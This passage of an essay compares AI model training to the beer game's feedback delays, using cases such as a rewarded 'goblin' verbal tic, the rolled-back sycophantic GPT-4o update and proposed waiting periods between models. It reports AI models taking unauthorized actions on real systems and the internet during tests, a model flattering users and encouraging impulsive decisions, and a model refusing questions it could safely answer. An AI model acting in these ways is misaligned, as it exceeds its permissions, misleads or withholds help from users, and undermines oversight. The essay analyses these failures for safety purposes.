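The reward applied only to answers in the Nerdy style, but the habit spread. During training, goblins became more common without the Nerdy prompt too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A rewarded tic appears in more answers, some of these become examples, and the model that learns from them uses the tic even more. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

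A simple equation shows why it matters to clean up the data as well as the reward:

h(n+1) = a + b × h(n)

Here h(n) is the rate at which the model of generation n uses the tic, a is how much the reward adds to that rate in each generation, and b is the share of the rate that recycled answers carry into the next generation. With b = 0.5, the rate levels off at 2a and halves with every generation once the reward is removed. With b = 0.9, it levels off at 10a and takes about seven generations to halve after the reward is removed. If b is above 1, the rate keeps growing even without the reward. Removing the reward sets a to zero, while filtering the data lowers b.

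OpenAI gives no estimate of b. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. But either the old reward or the recycled answers could explain the increase.

### An update that OpenAI reversed within days

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited the flattery.

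The usual tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and the company decided to trust the users.

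OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The delay in this case was short, and the main failure was OpenAI's choice of evidence. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person may enjoy a flattering answer, rate it highly and regret the advice a month later. Players of the simulated service firm made a similar mistake when they chose the strategy that brought gains soonest.

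OpenAI could end the flattery quickly because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o. It had no goblin-free version of GPT-5.5 to restore.

### Other late discoveries

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident that took about seven months to discover. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real computer system during a cybersecurity test. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the model access to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but missed this one because it overlooked a set of transcripts. It found the incident in August while collecting material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases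 as severe.

By August, Anthropic had also trained Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet in a separate British test. Nobody knows whether discovering the January incident earlier would have changed these later models. The incident was discovered late, although the evidence had been in an unexamined transcript from the first day. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such misalignment and renewed its efforts to remove training tasks that reward such behavior.

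Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error in training that affected three Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. It suggests that an audit after the earlier models might have kept the error from affecting the last one.

Causes are also hard to identify when several changes overlap. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

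| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| A bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The first two changes overlapped for twelve days and affected different groups of users, so the result looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. These were product changes, not training changes, and product changes take effect as soon as users receive them. If the effects took several months to appear, a developer would have to tell apart many more changes.

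### Too warm, then too cold

ChatGPT's tone has gone back and forth in a way that looks like an oscillation:

| Date | Complaint | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o flatters people. | It restores the previous version. |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 is cold and formal. | It lets some subscribers keep GPT-4o and makes GPT-5 warmer. |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is overfamiliar. | It looks for verbal tics. |
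| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant is preachy and overbearing. | It releases GPT-5.3 Instant with a plainer style. |

A feedback delay could explain GPT-5's coldness. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would steer its models away from flattery, and it released GPT-5 a little over three months later. If OpenAI kept strengthening its measures against flattery before it could see their effect on users, the coldness would be an overcorrection. However, OpenAI has not given this explanation, and its accounts do not include the dates of the training decisions or a measure of warmth for comparing the models.

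Differences in taste explain the events of August 2025 at least as well. OpenAI was still releasing GPT-5 when it promised that paying Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o, in an announcement reproduced by Willison (2025). Some of the early disappointment arose because the system that chose a model for each question had broken down the day before.

OpenAI then added phrases such as "good question" to GPT-5's answers. Its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. But the headline of Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* already mentions a backlash. A shorter feedback delay will not satisfy everyone if some users miss the old warmth and others dislike the new warmth.

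Complaints can cause swings in tone even without a delay. People who like the current tone have little reason to write in, so a company that acts on complaints hears mostly from people who preferred the previous tone after every change. OpenAI's remedy is to let users adjust the tone themselves, which makes sense if tastes differ.

The March 2026 correction probably has mixed causes. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the previous model refused questions it could have answered safely and made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. Most people would presumably call these faults, but whether "Stop. Take a breath" comforts or irritates depends more on the reader.

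### From inventory to training

If we compare training with the beer game, the stock is some feature of the released model's behavior, such as how much it flatters users. An order is a change to the training data or rewards. The supply line is everything that has yet to reach users: training runs under way, data that models have already generated, and reward changes waiting for the next release.

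Suppose a team makes one change a month and needs four months to see the effect in users' conversations. It sees the result of its January change in May, after making three more changes. If the model flatters people 8 percentage points too often and each change lowers that rate by 4 points, the four changes together lower it by 16 points. That is twice the excess, so by August the users who complained about flattery in January will find the model curt.

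A company with several teams can have this problem even if nobody forgets anything. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that it often tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them in one model. If three teams each try to remove the same fault and count only their own pending changes, their combined changes will overcorrect, much like those of the firms that could not see one another's orders.

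No experiment has studied AI developers at this task. The cases above show that months can pass before a developer finds a fault or its cause, and the fault can reach new models in the meantime. None of them shows a developer repeating a correction because the last one had not yet taken effect, the mistake most players made in the beer game. When OpenAI first measured the goblins, it did too little. The cases are also a poor sample, since they come largely from the companies' own accounts, and companies have little reason to write about corrections that worked.

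### Where the comparison breaks down

A case of beer on order will add exactly one case to the stock, but nobody can predict the effect of a new reward so precisely. A developer can list every pending change and still not know their combined effect. The Nerdy reward changed answers outside the Nerdy personality, and the GPT-4o changes had a different effect together than alone. A correction can also disturb something else. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports that OpenAI's safety tests showed some trade-offs when it made the model less cautious.

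The comparison also assumes that changes accumulate. A team that strengthens its penalty for flattery a little every month is like the manager who keeps ordering. But a team that tests several values and sets a new penalty for each model replaces its earlier decision, so it has no accumulated corrections that have yet to take effect.

A developer can roll back a model release, whereas players in the beer game can't send beer back. The GPT-4o rollback took about a day and needed no new training. This makes some mistakes much easier to correct than they are in the game, provided the older version is still acceptable. A rollback doesn't affect training runs already under way or data the faulty model has already produced.

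Developers can also test a model before release, which shortens the delay from months to days for faults that the tests cover, but it is hard to know what to test for. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery in April 2025 and presumably none for goblins later that year. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only in the full variety of real use. The delay therefore remains long for faults that nobody expected.

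The biggest difference from the beer game is that recycled answers add a reinforcing loop, in which a habit produces more of itself. A beer game player with too much stock can stop ordering, and customers will slowly buy the surplus. A model's habit, however, may grow from one generation to the next while its developers wait to learn more. The patience that prevents overcorrection in the beer game can therefore let a fault spread in training.

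### What developers could do

Theory strongly supports keeping a record of pending changes, since a manager who counts everything on order can correct quickly without causing swings. Experiments are less encouraging about whether a list alone would help. Players of the investment game could see their supply line but mostly made no clear use of it, and announcing the best rule in the beer game did not clearly raise β. The record should therefore be part of the decision. For example, anyone proposing a new reward against flattery could be required to estimate how much the pending changes will reduce it, then propose a correction only for the rest.

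Such a record would not have prevented the goblins, because nobody knew that the Nerdy reward favored them, but it would have shown afterwards which runs and datasets the reward had affected. It could also help with overlapping changes like those in Claude Code, where the date of each change is a useful clue.

Smaller corrections can help. They prevent growing swings in the simple model, and players of the investment game who made them tended to score better. A budget limit likewise helped the AI models that played the beer game.

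The effects of small corrections are harder to measure, a drawback that does not appear in the beer game. A developer needs about four times as much data to detect an effect half as large with the same reliability. This hardly matters for a common word in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it matters a great deal for a rare and dangerous behavior. Caution is also the wrong response to a serious fault with a known cause and a quick remedy. The GPT-4o rollback was a large correction, but its effect was visible within a day or two, so OpenAI had no need to repeat it before seeing whether it had worked.

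Measuring earlier has the best experimental support of these suggestions. Longer delays worsened control in both the T-shirt game and the simulated temperature task, and shortening a delay does not require anyone to understand it better.

Developers who measure early still have to measure the right thing. The A/B test of GPT-4o gave a quick but misleading result. The goblin count of November 2025 was correct, but OpenAI did not yet look for the cause. When it later compared answers with and without creature words, the Nerdy reward stood out immediately. A developer could run similar comparisons on a new reward before using it, at least for a broad list of words and habits. OpenAI has since built new auditing tools.

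Real use can also provide evidence sooner. Sheahan describes a method in which reasoning models search users' responses for signs of unknown faults. OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some updates before release, and Anthropic now wants to gradually release changes that might make Claude Code less capable and observe them for a while. These ideas are reasonable, but neither company has published a controlled comparison of its old and new procedures.

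It is worth leaving extra time before the next training run to protect against unexpected faults. The beer game experiment supports this only by analogy, because the spare stock that made teams much steadier protected them from their partners' unexpected orders, not from faults.

The goblins are a better argument for waiting. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality the month it launched GPT-5.4, so within weeks it had traced the goblins at least to that personality. If it had waited those weeks before training GPT-5.5, it could perhaps have removed the reward first. But waiting only helps if someone uses the time to investigate. OpenAI had about four months between November and March and did not find the cause, because the problem seemed harmless.

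Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and cybersecurity tests after its models took unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It later postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted this delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It is too early to know whether the extra weeks will prevent any faults.

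### Would a slower pace help?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should improve its models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). In November he published a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

The plan includes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. Amodei's main aim is to keep AI models from building ever better successors without human understanding. Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the rule on itself.

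A waiting period would also give developers time to find faults in a model before it helps shape the next one. The known cases suggest that 60 to 90 days may be too short. OpenAI took about four months after its first goblin count to discover the link to the Nerdy personality, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. Both companies could have made these discoveries sooner if they had looked harder, and a mandatory wait might give them a reason to do so.

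Several writers have calculated how much the wait would slow AI progress. They all use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their estimates are not independent:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 37 days until superintelligence |
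| Six-week delay of one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

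Waiting for feedback on a new model helps less if researchers keep planning new rewards and generating new data with the old one, because the supply line of decisions whose effects haven't appeared keeps growing. A developer who wants to learn from the wait also has to hold back some decisions.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) considers forbidding the next training run until the tests are finished, but decides against it. The rule would give developers a reason to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing. Improved methods would also accumulate during the delay and presumably take effect together once training resumed. This worry is reasonable, since players of the T-shirt game had more trouble when delayed production arrived all at once.

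Some critics think Amodei's proposal does not go far enough, but their reasons have little to do with feedback delays. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, because he thinks making the risks very small will take many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment inadequate and wants development to stop. Amodei considers a stop neither feasible nor desirable. He points out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so waiting even six weeks would put a company at a serious disadvantage if it waited alone.

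Another objection is that faster cycles can also bring faster feedback. A company that releases models more often can make fewer changes to each one and learn sooner what those changes do. OpenAI's experience offers some support, since its tests missed the flattery but users revealed it within two days. But the objection is weak against Amodei's waiting period, which restricts a new model's use in research and would not by itself keep the public from using it. It applies more directly to postponed releases and training runs.

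Whether faster cycles help depends on how quickly the evidence arrives. The table applies the stability condition for a manager who ignores her supply line to a developer who ignores pending changes:

| Time between changes | Time until the effect is known | Changes made in the meantime | Swings grow if each change corrects more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 3 | 44% of the gap |
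| Half a month | 4 months | 7 | 21% of the gap |
| Half a month | 2 months | 3 | 44% of the gap |
| 1 month | 2 months | 1 | 100% of the gap |

If a company makes changes twice as often but takes as long as before to understand their effects, each correction has to be less than half as strong. If it also understands the effects twice as fast, it is as stable as before, and any swings end in half the time. The objection is right for faults that users notice within days, but weaker for harm that builds up over months of conversations, because releasing more often does not make that harm appear sooner.

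AI may speed up the investigation. OpenAI used Codex, its programming tool, to compare the answers with and without goblins, and Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty Claude Code changes and the surrounding code, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. But annawang expects some problems in more capable models to take longer to find, such as those that appear only during long tasks or when many copies work together. She therefore suggests that the waiting period might start at 10 days and gradually rise to 90.
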